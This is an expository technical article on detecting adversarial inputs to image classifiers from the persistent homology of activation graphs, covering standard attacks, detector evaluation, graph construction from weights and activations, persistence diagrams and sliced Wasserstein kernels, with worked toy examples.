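# Detecting Adversarial Inputs from the Persistent Homology of Activation Graphs

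## Adversarial inputs and the detectors built to catch them

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. A network that recognizes a photograph of a cat may label it a bus after pixel changes that no person would notice. Researchers have built many detectors that try to flag such inputs before anyone relies on the network's answer.

One family of these detectors represents the network's computation on a single input as a weighted graph, then summarizes the graph with persistent homology. This technique from topology records how connected pieces appear and merge as edges join the graph in order of weight. The detector flags an input whose summary differs from those of unaltered inputs. *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (Gebhart and Schrater, 2017) proposed the method, and *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective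 on the Topology of Neural Networks* (Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob, 2022) extended it to somewhat larger networks. Both papers used image classifiers that were small even for their time.

### Classifiers and small perturbations

A feedforward classifier computes its answer in layers of neurons, each of which holds one number, its activation. In the input layer, the activations are the pixel values. Every later neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and a constant, the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The most common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In matrix form, a layer computes h′ = ReLU(Wh + b), where h holds the previous layer's activations, W the weights and b the biases.

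The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Training fixes the weights W and biases b, but the activations still change from input to input, and topological detectors depend on that change.

An attacker starts from a clean input x and looks for a nearby x′ that gets a wrong label. The attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Two measures of the distance between x and x′ are common, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) define both in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* for pixel values between 0 and 1. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

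The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Take an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 in both. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 therefore allows the faint change to the whole image but forbids the conspicuous change to one pixel, while an L2 limit of 1 does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such norm matches human perception perfectly.

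### Three attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed limit ε. It starts at a random point within ε of the clean image and computes the gradient of the loss (a measure of the network's error) with respect to each pixel. It then moves each pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and moves any pixel that is now beyond ε back to the limit. For the L-infinity norm, one step is x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the move back to the limit. PGD repeats this step, while the older fast gradient sign method takes it only once. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do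 much better.

Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) turns the problem around and searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. Let m be the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class, so that m is negative once the target class wins. The attack uses gradient descent to minimize

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(m, −κ),

and a binary search finds a suitable constant c. The confidence parameter κ sets the margin by which the target class should win. At κ = 0 the formula gives no reward for going past a tie, so the attack ends just over the decision boundary. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, a further slight change may then undo the misclassification. At κ = 20 the formula keeps rewarding progress until the target logit leads by 20. Confidence costs distortion: in Gebhart and Schrater's MNIST experiments, average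 distortion rose from 1.83 to 3.54 when they raised κ from 0 to 20.

Both attacks need gradients, but the Boundary attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), needs only the network's final label. It starts with an image that already gets a wrong label, such as random noise, and moves it toward the clean image. Each step combines a random sideways move, which keeps the distance to the clean image constant, with a small move inward, and the attack keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The perturbations were still about as small as those of gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, the median squared distortion per pixel value was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for C&W at its default settings.

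### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. An adversarial input made for one network often fools another, even one trained on different data, so an attacker with only black-box access can use a transferred attack. The attacker trains a substitute network, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting inputs to the target.

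These terms describe an attacker's knowledge of the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) also distinguish attackers by their knowledge of the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has no access to the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters.

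An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defense. If that defense is a detector, the attack must fool the classifier and the detector at the same time. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the design of such attacks cannot be automated, because each defense requires its own attack.

The term "white-box" is easy to misread in papers on detection because it can refer to access to the classifier alone. Goibert and colleagues use it for PGD and C&W attacks that had full access to the classifier but did not account for the detector. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, the attacker had zero knowledge.

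### Why detect at all

Researchers turned to detection because attempts to classify adversarial inputs correctly were failing. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no defense had managed it by 2017. Detecting these inputs seems easier, since the system only has to recognize them and refuse to answer.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a system robust with detection at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2, so the advantage of detection over robust classification is smaller than it looks. A system is robust with detection at distance ε for a clean input x if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within ε of x. Given an input x′ within ε/2 of x, the new classifier uses the system's label if the system accepts x′, and that label is correct. If the system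 rejects x′, the classifier searches the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts, and uses its label. The search must succeed because x is in that range, and the label is correct because any input found is within ε of x.

This search is too slow to run on a real network, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier. Tramèr offers it as a way to check whether a detector's claimed accuracy is plausible. At the time, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data kept about 79% accuracy when an attacker could shift each pixel value by 4/255. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a classifier, however slow, with 90% at 4/255. That would be a breakthrough, which gives reason to doubt the detector's claimed accuracy. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier far more robust than the best known ones. The theorem concerns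 the worst input an attacker could find, though, and a detector may still do well against attackers who are unaware of it. Most published scores measure performance against such attackers.

### How to score a detector

A false positive is a clean input that the detector flags, and a false negative is an adversarial input that it lets through. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures performance without depending on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

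A detector can score well on a test set and still be impractical to use. Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches every adversarial input but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It will raise about 50 false alarms for each real attack. This problem is easy to miss in experiments because they often use balanced test sets. Gebhart and Schrater, for example, used 450 clean inputs and 450 adversarial ones.

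### Two rival detectors

Goibert and colleagues compare their topological detector with two others that also read a network's activations. Neither of these builds a graph.

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data occupy around a given point. In m dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the m-th power of its radius, so m can be estimated from how quickly the number of neighbors inside the ball grows as it expands. For each layer, the detector measures the distances r₁ to rₖ from an input's activations to those of its k nearest neighbors in a batch of 100 clean inputs, with k set to 20 or 30. The LID estimate is −1 divided by the average of log(rᵢ/rₖ). Ma and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs should have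 higher LID because they lie just off the surface that clean data occupy and have neighbors from several parts of it. A logistic regression classifies the input using the estimates from all the layers.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. From clean training data they compute a mean μ for each class and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score of an input with activations f is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ). A deviation adds more to this distance in directions where clean inputs vary little. The detector computes this score at several layers, and a logistic regression again weights the scores.

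Lee and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.958 for their own method and 0.822 for LID against C&W on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet (a deep network with shortcuts between layers). Ma and colleagues had reported 0.989 for LID against the same kind of attack on the same images, but with a different network. AUCs from different papers are hard to compare because each depends on the whole set-up.

Transferred attacks gave conflicting results too. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found LID ineffective against adversarial inputs generated on another network. Goibert and colleagues later found that it remained effective on two small networks. Their substitute networks shared the target's architecture, which may explain the difference.

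A detector's training data also matters. Ma's and Lee's teams both trained the final logistic regression on attack examples. Other detectors learn only from clean data and flag inputs that look unfamiliar. This is closer to a defender's real situation, because defenders can't know in advance which attack they will face.

A detector trained on one attack can also do worse than chance on another. Ma and colleagues tested a detector that measures how much a network's predictions vary when random neurons are switched off. They trained it on a single-step gradient attack and tested it on a 50-step version, which pushes inputs far past the decision boundary. The AUC was 0.03, an almost perfectly backwards ranking. They suggest this was probably because the network's predictions varied even less for these inputs than for clean ones. LID had an AUC of 0.92 on the same test.

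Goibert and colleagues tested two competing detectors, LID and Mahalanobis, on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, against a weak PGD attack (ε = 0.01). With attack examples in the training data, LID reached an AUC of 0.835 and Mahalanobis 0.772. With clean data only, they reached 0.776 and 0.712. Goibert and colleagues' main results all use clean-only training, so both detectors look weaker there than in the papers that introduced them.

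### Three graphs of one network

A topological detector works on a graph of the network, and there is more than one way to build that graph. The obvious way is to use neurons as vertices and connections as edges, with each edge labeled by its trained weight. This weight graph is the same for every input, so it cannot separate clean inputs from adversarial ones. A correlation graph joins neurons whose activations rise and fall together over many inputs. It can characterize a network's behavior on a dataset, but correlations cannot be computed from a single input.

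The activation graph combines the network's fixed weights with the activations that one input produces. Each edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight times the activation of the neuron where the connection starts. For example, a connection of weight −0.5 from a neuron with activation 2 becomes an edge of weight 1. If another input gives that neuron an activation of zero, the edge disappears. Gebhart and Schrater describe the weight graph as the potential for information flow and the activation graph as the actual flow.

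Gebhart and Schrater were motivated by the failures of earlier detectors, citing Carlini and Wagner's demonstration that ten of them failed under attack. Adversarial inputs occur across many architectures and kinds of data, which suggested to Gebhart and Schrater that these inputs exploit something brittle in how networks represent data. They asked whether this leaves a trace in the structure of the network's computation. They also expected a detector that uses the whole network to depend less on the choice of attack than one that uses only the output. They tested four detection rules on a three-layer network for MNIST digits, and the best rule reached 98% accuracy.

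## Building a graph from one forward pass

To build the activation graph, a detector runs the network once on an input and stores every neuron's activation. The input pixels and the output scores count as neurons too. As a formula, the edge from a neuron u to a neuron v in the next layer has weight

φ(u, v) = |w h|,

where w is the trained weight of the connection and h is the activation of u. The product w h is the amount that u contributes to the sum v computes, so the edge weight is the size of that contribution.

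### A network with eight edges

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons a and b, and two output scores p and q:

- a = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)
- b = ReLU(0.5x₁ + 1.25x₂)
- p = 1.5a + 0.2b
- q = −0.4a + 0.6b

The clean input (1, 2) gives a = 1 and b = 3, and class p wins by 2.1 to 1.4. An attacker shifts the input to (0.9, 2.2). Now a = 0.5 and b = 3.2, and class q wins by 1.72 to 1.39. The two activation graphs have the same eight edges with different weights:

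| Edge | Weight for (1, 2) | Weight for (0.9, 2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ → a | 3 | 2.7 |
| x₂ → b | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| x₂ → a | 2 | 2.2 |
| b → q | 1.8 | 1.92 |
| a → p | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| b → p | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| x₁ → b | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| a → q | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The attacker changed each input by a tenth, so each edge weight in the first layer also changed by a tenth. But the edges out of neuron a lost half their weight, because the attack lowered both contributions to a. The contribution from x₁ fell from 3 to 2.7 and the one from x₂ fell from −2 to −2.2, so their sum fell from 1 to 0.5.

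All the edges out of a neuron share the factor h, so they grow and shrink together. For a network with fixed weights, the graph therefore contains no information beyond the sizes of the activations, which the LID and Mahalanobis detectors use directly. But the graph arranges that information to show which active neurons are strongly connected to one another.

### Signs, cancellation and biases

Persistent homology adds edges in order of weight, heaviest first. If the weights kept their signs, the edge from x₂ to a (−2) would enter last, even though it has a large effect on a. Gebhart and Schrater take absolute values because they consider a large negative contribution, which strongly suppresses the next neuron, as important as strong excitation. *Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks* (Gebhart and Schrater, 2019) keeps the same formula and treats only values near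 zero as negligible.

Discarding signs means that networks with different answers can have identical graphs. Suppose the weight from a to q were 0.4 instead of −0.4. The input (1, 2) would produce the same edge weights, but q would score 2.2, higher than p. This ambiguity is milder within one ReLU network, because hidden activations are never negative, so each connection between hidden neurons keeps the sign of its trained weight. But a persistence diagram doesn't record which connection produced which point, so the signs are still lost at that stage.

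Absolute values also hide cancellation. For the input (1, 3), neuron a receives 3 and −3, so its activation is zero, and the graph has two heavy edges into a and none out of it. Gebhart and Schrater describe edge weights as a flow of information, which is reasonable for a single connection, but a neuron with heavy edges into it may pass nothing on.

The graph also omits biases. Goibert and colleagues define their networks without any. *Topological Uncertainty* (Lacombe, Ike and colleagues, 2021) includes biases in the network but uses the same edge weight, which ignores them. If q had a bias of 1, it would score higher on the clean input, 2.4 to 2.1, but the graph would not change. A hidden neuron's bias does affect the graph indirectly, through that neuron's activation and its outgoing edges.

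Gebhart and Schrater (2019) mention that biases could be included in the graph but don't say how. One obvious way is to add a vertex with activation 1 and connect it to every neuron that has a bias. This vertex would also connect otherwise weakly related neurons, which is a drawback in a method that tracks connected components.

### Unrolling a convolution

In a fully connected layer, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and the matrix W lists all the connections. A convolutional layer instead slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image, so each output neuron connects only to the patch under the kernel at one position. To find the edges, the detector has to rewrite this sliding operation as multiplication by a large matrix of mostly zeros.

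Goibert and colleagues give an example with a 3 by 3 image whose pixels are 1 to 9, in reading order, and a 2 by 2 kernel with 10 and 20 in its top row and 30 and 40 in its bottom row. The kernel fits in four positions, so the matrix has four rows, and the flattened image has nine pixels, so it has nine columns:

```
10 20  0 30 40  0  0  0  0
 0 10 20  0 30 40  0  0  0
 0  0  0 10 20  0 30 40  0
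 0  0  0  0 10 20  0 30 40
```

The top row of the matrix represents the kernel at the upper left corner of the image, where it covers pixels 1, 2, 4 and 5. The edges from these pixels to the first output neuron therefore have weights 10, 40, 120 and 200. Moving the kernel one pixel to the right shifts these weights one column to the right in the next row of the matrix. Each row of the kernel thus produces a small block that is constant along its diagonals, called a Toeplitz matrix. Only 16 of the full matrix's 36 entries are nonzero, and the zeros produce no edges.

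Every row contains the same four kernel weights, but they multiply different activations. The kernel covers the central pixel in all four of its positions, so that pixel has edges of 200, 150, 100 and 50, while the pixel in the upper left corner has a single edge of 10. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives a larger example, in which a 3 by 3 kernel on a 4 by 4 image becomes a matrix with 4 rows, 16 columns and nine kernel weights in each row.

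If the input has several channels, such as red, green and blue, Gebhart and Schrater unroll each channel separately. A kernel that moves two pixels at a time has fewer positions, so the matrix has fewer rows. Padding surrounds the image with pixels whose activation is zero, so they add no edges. The matrix depends only on the network, so Goibert and colleagues compute it once and reuse it for every input.

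Even a small network produces a large graph this way. Gebhart and Schrater's 2017 network for MNIST has one convolutional layer with 32 kernels of 5 by 5 weights, followed by fully connected layers of 1,024 and 10 neurons. The convolution has only 800 kernel weights but unrolls into about 575,000 edges. It outputs 25,088 activations, each connected to all 1,024 neurons in the next layer, which adds 25.7 million edges. The graph for one small greyscale image has about 27,000 vertices and up to 26 million edges in total.

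### Pooling and shortcuts

A max-pooling layer shrinks an image by keeping only the largest activation in each patch. Gebhart and Schrater state in both papers that pooling fits their construction, but they don't show how. The natural choice would be to draw an edge with w = 1 from only the neuron with the largest activation in the patch. The connections would then depend on the input, whereas in other layers only the activations do. Average pooling is simpler because it is a convolution whose kernel weights are all equal.

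The shortcuts in a ResNet add the activations of one layer to those of a later layer. Goibert and colleagues compute a matrix of edge weights for each pair of connected layers and assemble these as blocks of a single matrix for the whole graph. A shortcut connects layers that aren't neighbors, so it needs its own block. If it copies activations unchanged, w = 1 and each edge has weight |h|. Their experiments made little use of shortcuts, though, because their ResNet graphs included only the last convolutional and linear layers.

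### Why layers differ in scale

Gebhart and Schrater found that average edge weights differed greatly between layers and that convolutional layers generally had heavier edges than fully connected ones. A likely reason is that neurons in fully connected layers add up more products. In their 2017 network, a convolutional neuron adds up at most 25 products, while a neuron in the first fully connected layer adds up as many as 25,088. For the two sums to be of similar size, the products in the fully connected layer must usually be much smaller.

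The scale is also partly arbitrary, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c. In the eight-edge network, dividing both weights into a by 10 and multiplying both weights out of a by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged for every input. In the activation graph, the edges out of a also keep their weights, but the edge from x₁ to a drops from 3 to 0.3, which takes it from the heaviest edge to the second lightest. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have quite different activation graphs.

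Differences in scale between layers matter when a detector discards light edges. Three of the four heaviest edges for the input (1, 2) are in the first layer, and the fourth leads to q. A single cutoff for the whole network that kept only these four edges would therefore remove the winning output p from the graph. Gebhart and Schrater apply their cutoff within each layer to prevent this. The differences in scale still affect the next step, which orders the edges from all layers together by weight.

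Lacombe and colleagues, whose score measures how unusual an input is, avoid the problem by building a separate graph for each pair of adjacent layers. The drawback is that no connected component can span more than two layers.

### Keeping the heaviest edges

Finding the persistent homology of a graph with 26 million edges takes a lot of computation for every input, so Gebhart and Schrater keep only the heaviest 1% of edges in each layer. The weights depend on the activations, so the edges they keep vary with the input, and the shape of the graph reflects which connections dominate the computation.

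The small network shows this if we keep only the heaviest edge in each layer. The clean input's graph then contains x₁ → a and b → q, which share no node. The adversarial input's graph contains x₂ → b and b → q, which form a path from an input to the winning output. The shape changed because x₂ → b, at 2.75, narrowly overtook x₁ → a, at 2.7.

But the heaviest edge and the classification need not change at the same point. The input (1, 2.35) also fools the network, with q ahead by 1.80 to 1.66, but it keeps the same two edges as the clean input, so a detector could notice it only through the edges' weights. A perturbation that acts through the lighter 99% of edges may leave even less trace, since those edges affect the graph only if their combined effect reaches a heavy edge later in the network.

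Gebhart and Schrater concluded from their detection results that many of the lighter edges may be noise. The results support only the weaker conclusion that the heaviest 1% of edges is enough to detect the attacks they tested. Goibert and colleagues also detect attacks, using edges selected by a criterion that tends to favor small trained weights.

### Keeping the under-optimized edges

Goibert and colleagues choose their edges before the network sees any input. For each connection they compute the magnitude increase,

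|w| − |w₀|,

where w₀ is the connection's weight at initialization, before training. They call connections with a low value under-optimized and keep a fixed fraction of them in each layer they use. They tuned the fraction for each network. It was 2.5% for a small convolutional network on MNIST, 5% for one on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), 27.5% for the SVHN ResNet and 30% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

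The criterion comes from research on pruning, the removal of connections that a network can do without. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained small networks, removed the lowest-scoring connections, reset the others to their initial values and trained again. Scoring by magnitude increase worked as well as scoring by final weight, and in some cases significantly better. Goibert and colleagues instead keep the lowest-scoring connections, on the hypothesis that attacks exploit connections that clean inputs barely use.

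Suppose that every weight in the eight-edge network had a size of 0.5 before training, and that the detector keeps half of the edges in each layer. It keeps x₁ → b and x₂ → a in the first layer, and b → p and a → q in the second. These four edges are the same for every input, so only their weights can differ between inputs. The graph still shows that the attack halves the weight of a → q, from 0.4 to 0.2, but it doesn't show the change of order between x₁ → a and x₂ → b, because the detector keeps neither edge.

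A small fixed selection of edges can still preserve much of the information in the activations. If a fully connected layer leads to 1,000 neurons, keeping 2.5% of its edges leaves an average of 25 per source neuron, and the weight of each edge varies in proportion to that neuron's activation. The heaviest-edge rule, by contrast, can drop weakly active neurons altogether. In a convolutional layer, all copies of a kernel weight have the same magnitude increase, so the fixed rule keeps or drops that weight everywhere in the image.

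"Under-optimized" is a loose name for what the formula measures. A weight that training shrank from 0.9 to 0.1 has a magnitude increase of −0.8, so it ranks among the most under-optimized even though training changed it a lot. A weight that went from −0.5 to 0.5 scores 0, but it would score 1 under movement, |w − w₀|, a separate criterion that Zhou and colleagues tested. *Detecting by Dissecting*, an earlier poster by Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob, used the movement formula but labeled it "Magnitude Increase", so it doesn't select quite the same edges as the 2022 paper.

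There is some evidence that the choice of edges matters. On the poster, under-optimized edges gave better detection than the same number of random edges. In the 2022 paper, under-optimized edges also gave a higher AUC than well-optimized edges on the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

Unlike the heaviest-edge rule, the fixed rule requires the network's saved initial weights. Goibert and colleagues didn't have these for a ResNet they had downloaded already trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, so they selected edges by the final size |w| alone. That size doesn't show whether a small weight started small or shrank during training.

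## Turning the graph into a persistence diagram

Homology counts the features of a shape by dimension. The group H0 counts connected components and H1 counts loops, so a circle has one of each, while a filled disc has one component and no loop. Persistent homology builds up the shape in stages, called a filtration, and records when each feature appears (its birth) and when it disappears (its death). The persistence diagram is the set of points (birth, death), and a feature's lifetime is the difference between the two values.

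For an activation graph, each stage adds the next heaviest edge. Standard software adds the smallest values first, because a small value usually means that two points are close together. Goibert and colleagues therefore negate each weight before running the software.

*Persistent Homology* (Edelsbrunner and Morozov, 2017) compares a component's lifetime to a mountain peak's prominence, which is how far a climber must descend from the peak before climbing to a higher one. The south summit of Everest is higher than any other mountain, but it has little prominence because the main summit is close. In an activation graph, edge weight takes the place of height. A component appears at a locally heavy edge and lasts until lighter edges connect it to a component whose heaviest edge outweighs its own.

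### Merging components

The algorithm for H0 needs only a sorted list and a record of which neurons are connected:

1. Sort the edges from heaviest to lightest.
2. Take the next edge, of weight w. If a neuron at either end is new, give it its own component, born at w.
3. If the two ends are in different components, merge them. The older component, which has the larger birth value, continues. The younger one dies and leaves the point (birth, w).
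4. If the two ends are already in the same component, the edge closes a loop and H0 doesn't change.
5. Return to step 2 until no edges remain.

A data structure called union-find tracks the components. Each neuron points to another neuron in its component, and following the pointers leads to a single representative. Two neurons are in the same component if their pointers lead to the same representative, and merging two components only requires redirecting one pointer.

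At least one component never merges into an older one. Goibert and colleagues give such survivors an infinite death value. Gebhart and Schrater instead let them die at the weight of the lightest edge, which keeps every coordinate finite. With their rule, the eight-edge network gives the following result for the clean input (1, 2):

| Edge | Weight | Effect | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → a | 3 | a component appears | |
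| x₂ → b | 2.5 | another component appears | |
| x₂ → a | 2 | the two components merge | (2.5, 2) |
| b → q | 1.8 | q joins | (1.8, 1.8) |
| a → p | 1.5 | p joins | (1.5, 1.5) |
| b → p | 0.6 | a loop closes | |
| x₁ → b | 0.5 | a loop closes | |
| a → q | 0.4 | a loop closes, and the survivor dies | (3, 0.4) |

Points with equal coordinates lie on the diagonal of the diagram and have no lifetime, so comparisons between diagrams ignore them. That leaves the points (3, 0.4) and (2.5, 2). The adversarial input (0.9, 2.2) gives the points (2.75, 0.2) and (2.7, 2.2).

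The persistence diagram does not show the change in a → p, the edge that changed most. The attack halved this edge's weight, from 1.5 to 0.75, and the edge supplied most of the winning score on the clean input. But with either weight, p is new when the edge arrives and a already belongs to a component, so p joins that component at the moment of its birth.

Only an edge whose two neurons are both new can start an off-diagonal point, so that edge must outweigh every other edge connected to either neuron. The example has two such edges, x₁ → a and x₂ → b. Any other edge can affect the diagram only if it merges two components that such edges started or is the lightest edge in the graph.

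### The maximum spanning forest

The H0 diagram depends only on the edges that merge components, plus the lightest edge when it sets the death of the components that survive to the end. If the graph is connected, the merging edges form a maximum spanning tree, which connects all the neurons without a loop and has the largest possible total weight. If the graph is in several pieces, each piece has its own tree, and together the trees form a maximum spanning forest. Births also depend only on these edges, because a neuron's first edge can't close a loop and so always belongs to the forest.

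A forest on V vertices has at most V − 1 edges. In Gebhart and Schrater's 2017 network, that limit is about 27,000 edges out of as many as 26 million, or 0.1%.

Finding the forest is fast for a graph of this kind. *Neural Persistence* (Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the running time for n edges as O(n log n) for sorting and O(n α(n)) for union-find, where α grows so slowly that it is effectively constant. On a laptop processor, Lacombe and colleagues extracted the spanning tree of one layer with 784 × 512 connections in 0.03 seconds, but loading the matrix into the topology software took up to 0.9 seconds. At that rate, loading Gebhart and Schrater's full graph would take about a minute per input.

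### When neurons are born

The later paper *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton, 2019) adds each neuron together with its first edge, as in the algorithm above. Goibert and colleagues also set a component's birth value by its first edge. Rieck's and Lacombe's teams add all the neurons before any edges, so every component has the same birth value and the only information is in the death values, which are the weights of the maximum spanning tree.

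For the whole eight-edge graph, the deaths are:

- 3, 2.5, 2, 1.8 and 1.5 for the clean input
- 2.75, 2.7, 2.2, 1.92 and 0.75 for the adversarial input

The fall from 1.5 to 0.75 is now easy to see. Diagrams are also easier to compare, because every connected graph on the same neurons gives the same number of points. If each neuron is instead born at its first edge, the number of off-diagonal points varies from input to input.

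The drawback is that every neuron gets a point, even if it only attaches weakly to a large component. Setting each neuron's birth at its first edge removes these points and leaves a smaller diagram of strong, separate groups of connections. The example shows that this filter can remove the largest effect of an attack, but not how often that happens in a trained network.

### Why detectors set loops aside

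A loop disappears from H1 when something fills its interior, as a disc fills a circle. A plain graph has only vertices and edges, so nothing fills its loops. Some methods treat any three mutually connected vertices as a filled triangle, but a layered graph has no triangles if every edge joins neighboring layers, so its loops still last until the end of the filtration. Shortcuts that skip a layer can create triangles, and some loops may then disappear earlier.

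The final number of loops is therefore fixed by simple counting. Suppose all V neurons are in place at the start, and the finished graph has E edges and C components. Getting from V components to C takes V − C mergers, and every other edge closes a loop, so the number of loops is

E − V + C.

In the example, this is 8 − 6 + 1 = 3. It is the same for both inputs and changes only if some edges vanish or the detector selects a different number of edges.

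Loops appear at weights 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for the clean input and at 0.64, 0.45 and 0.2 for the adversarial one. If all neurons are present from the start, H0 and H1 together contain every edge weight, because each edge either merges two components or closes a loop. Ignoring H1 therefore discards almost all the weights in a dense graph.

Gebhart and Schrater left out loops because they found it hard to say what a loop means for the network's decision, and because the many loops with the same death value slowed comparisons. Their abstract mentions the "first homology group", but the method uses H0.

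In *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yeh and Yang (2025) give a different reason for using only H0 on activation graphs. They write that a graph between two layers cannot contain a circle. This is incorrect, because x₁, a, x₂ and b form a loop of four edges. Such graphs have no triangles, so their loops never fill in.

### Distances between diagrams

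To compare two diagrams, one matches each point with a point in the other diagram or with the diagonal, since the diagrams may have different numbers of points. The distance between two points is the larger of their differences in birth and death. A point's distance to the diagonal is half its lifetime.

The bottleneck distance is the longest distance in a matching, for the matching γ that makes this as short as possible:

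d∞(D, D′) = min over γ of max ‖u − γ(u)‖∞.

The Wasserstein distance of order p adds up all the distances instead:

Wₚ(D, D′) = min over γ of (Σ ‖u − γ(u)‖∞ᵖ)^(1/p).

A larger p gives more weight to the points that move farthest, and the distance approaches the bottleneck distance as p goes to infinity. Gebhart and Schrater use p = 2.

In the example, the best matching pairs (3, 0.4) with (2.75, 0.2), at a distance of 0.25, and (2.5, 2) with (2.7, 2.2), at a distance of 0.2. The bottleneck distance is therefore 0.25, W₁ is 0.45 and W₂ is about 0.32. The matching doesn't depend on which neurons produced the points, so it pairs the two surviving components even though one started at x₁ → a and the other at x₂ → b.

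Finding the best matching is slow for large diagrams, but when all births are equal, it only requires sorting both lists of deaths and pairing them in order. Lacombe and colleagues take the root of the mean squared difference between the sorted lists, which is 0.38 for the example. The bottleneck distance between these lists is 0.75, the full change in a → p.

### From a distance to a kernel

A support vector machine, a standard classifier, can work from similarities between inputs instead of from lists of features. The similarity function, or kernel, has to behave like an inner product: mathematicians call it positive definite. A common recipe turns a distance d into the kernel exp(−d/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The recipe is valid for every σ only if d is conditionally negative definite, which means that

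Σ aᵢaⱼ d(Dᵢ, Dⱼ) ≤ 0

for all diagrams D₁, …, Dₙ and all numbers a₁, …, aₙ that sum to zero.

The ordinary distance W₁ fails this condition, as Carrière, Cuturi and Oudot (2017) point out in *Sliced Wasserstein Kernel for Persistence Diagrams*. They replace it with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which satisfies the condition and needs only sorting. The procedure is as follows:

1. Add to each diagram the projections of the other diagram's points onto the diagonal, so that both have the same number of points.
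2. Choose a direction θ and project all the points onto a line in that direction.
3. Sort the two lists of projected values, match them in order and add up the absolute differences.
4. Average the result over all directions.

If α₁(θ) ≤ α₂(θ) ≤ … and β₁(θ) ≤ β₂(θ) ≤ … are the sorted values, then

SW(D, D′) = (1/π) ∫ Σ |αᵢ(θ) − βᵢ(θ)| dθ,

with θ running from −π/2 to π/2. The kernel is exp(−SW/2σ²).

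The birth axis is one such direction. Along it, the clean diagram in the example has the values 3 and 2.5, plus 1.475 and 2.45 from projecting the adversarial diagram's points onto the diagonal. The adversarial diagram has 2.75 and 2.7, plus 1.7 and 2.25 from projecting the clean diagram's points. Sorting both lists and matching them in order gives differences of 0.225, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.25, which total 0.875. In practice, a program averages over a finite number of directions, and Goibert and colleagues use 50 in their detector.

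Carrière and colleagues proved that the sliced distance is at most 2√2 times W₁. Uribe Castañeda and Petrache (2026), in *Projected and Reflected Sliced Wasserstein Kernels for Persistence Diagrams*, showed that the smallest possible factor is 4√2/π, about 1.8. So two diagrams that are close under W₁ are also close under the sliced distance.

The guarantee in the other direction is much weaker. For diagrams with at most N points, Uribe Castañeda and Petrache prove that SW is at least

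2W₁ / (π(1 + 2N(2N − 1))).

With 1,000 points, this allows the sliced distance to be as small as one six-millionth of W₁. This is a worst case, and the kernel may separate real diagrams well, but the theorem gives only a weak guarantee of that for large graphs.

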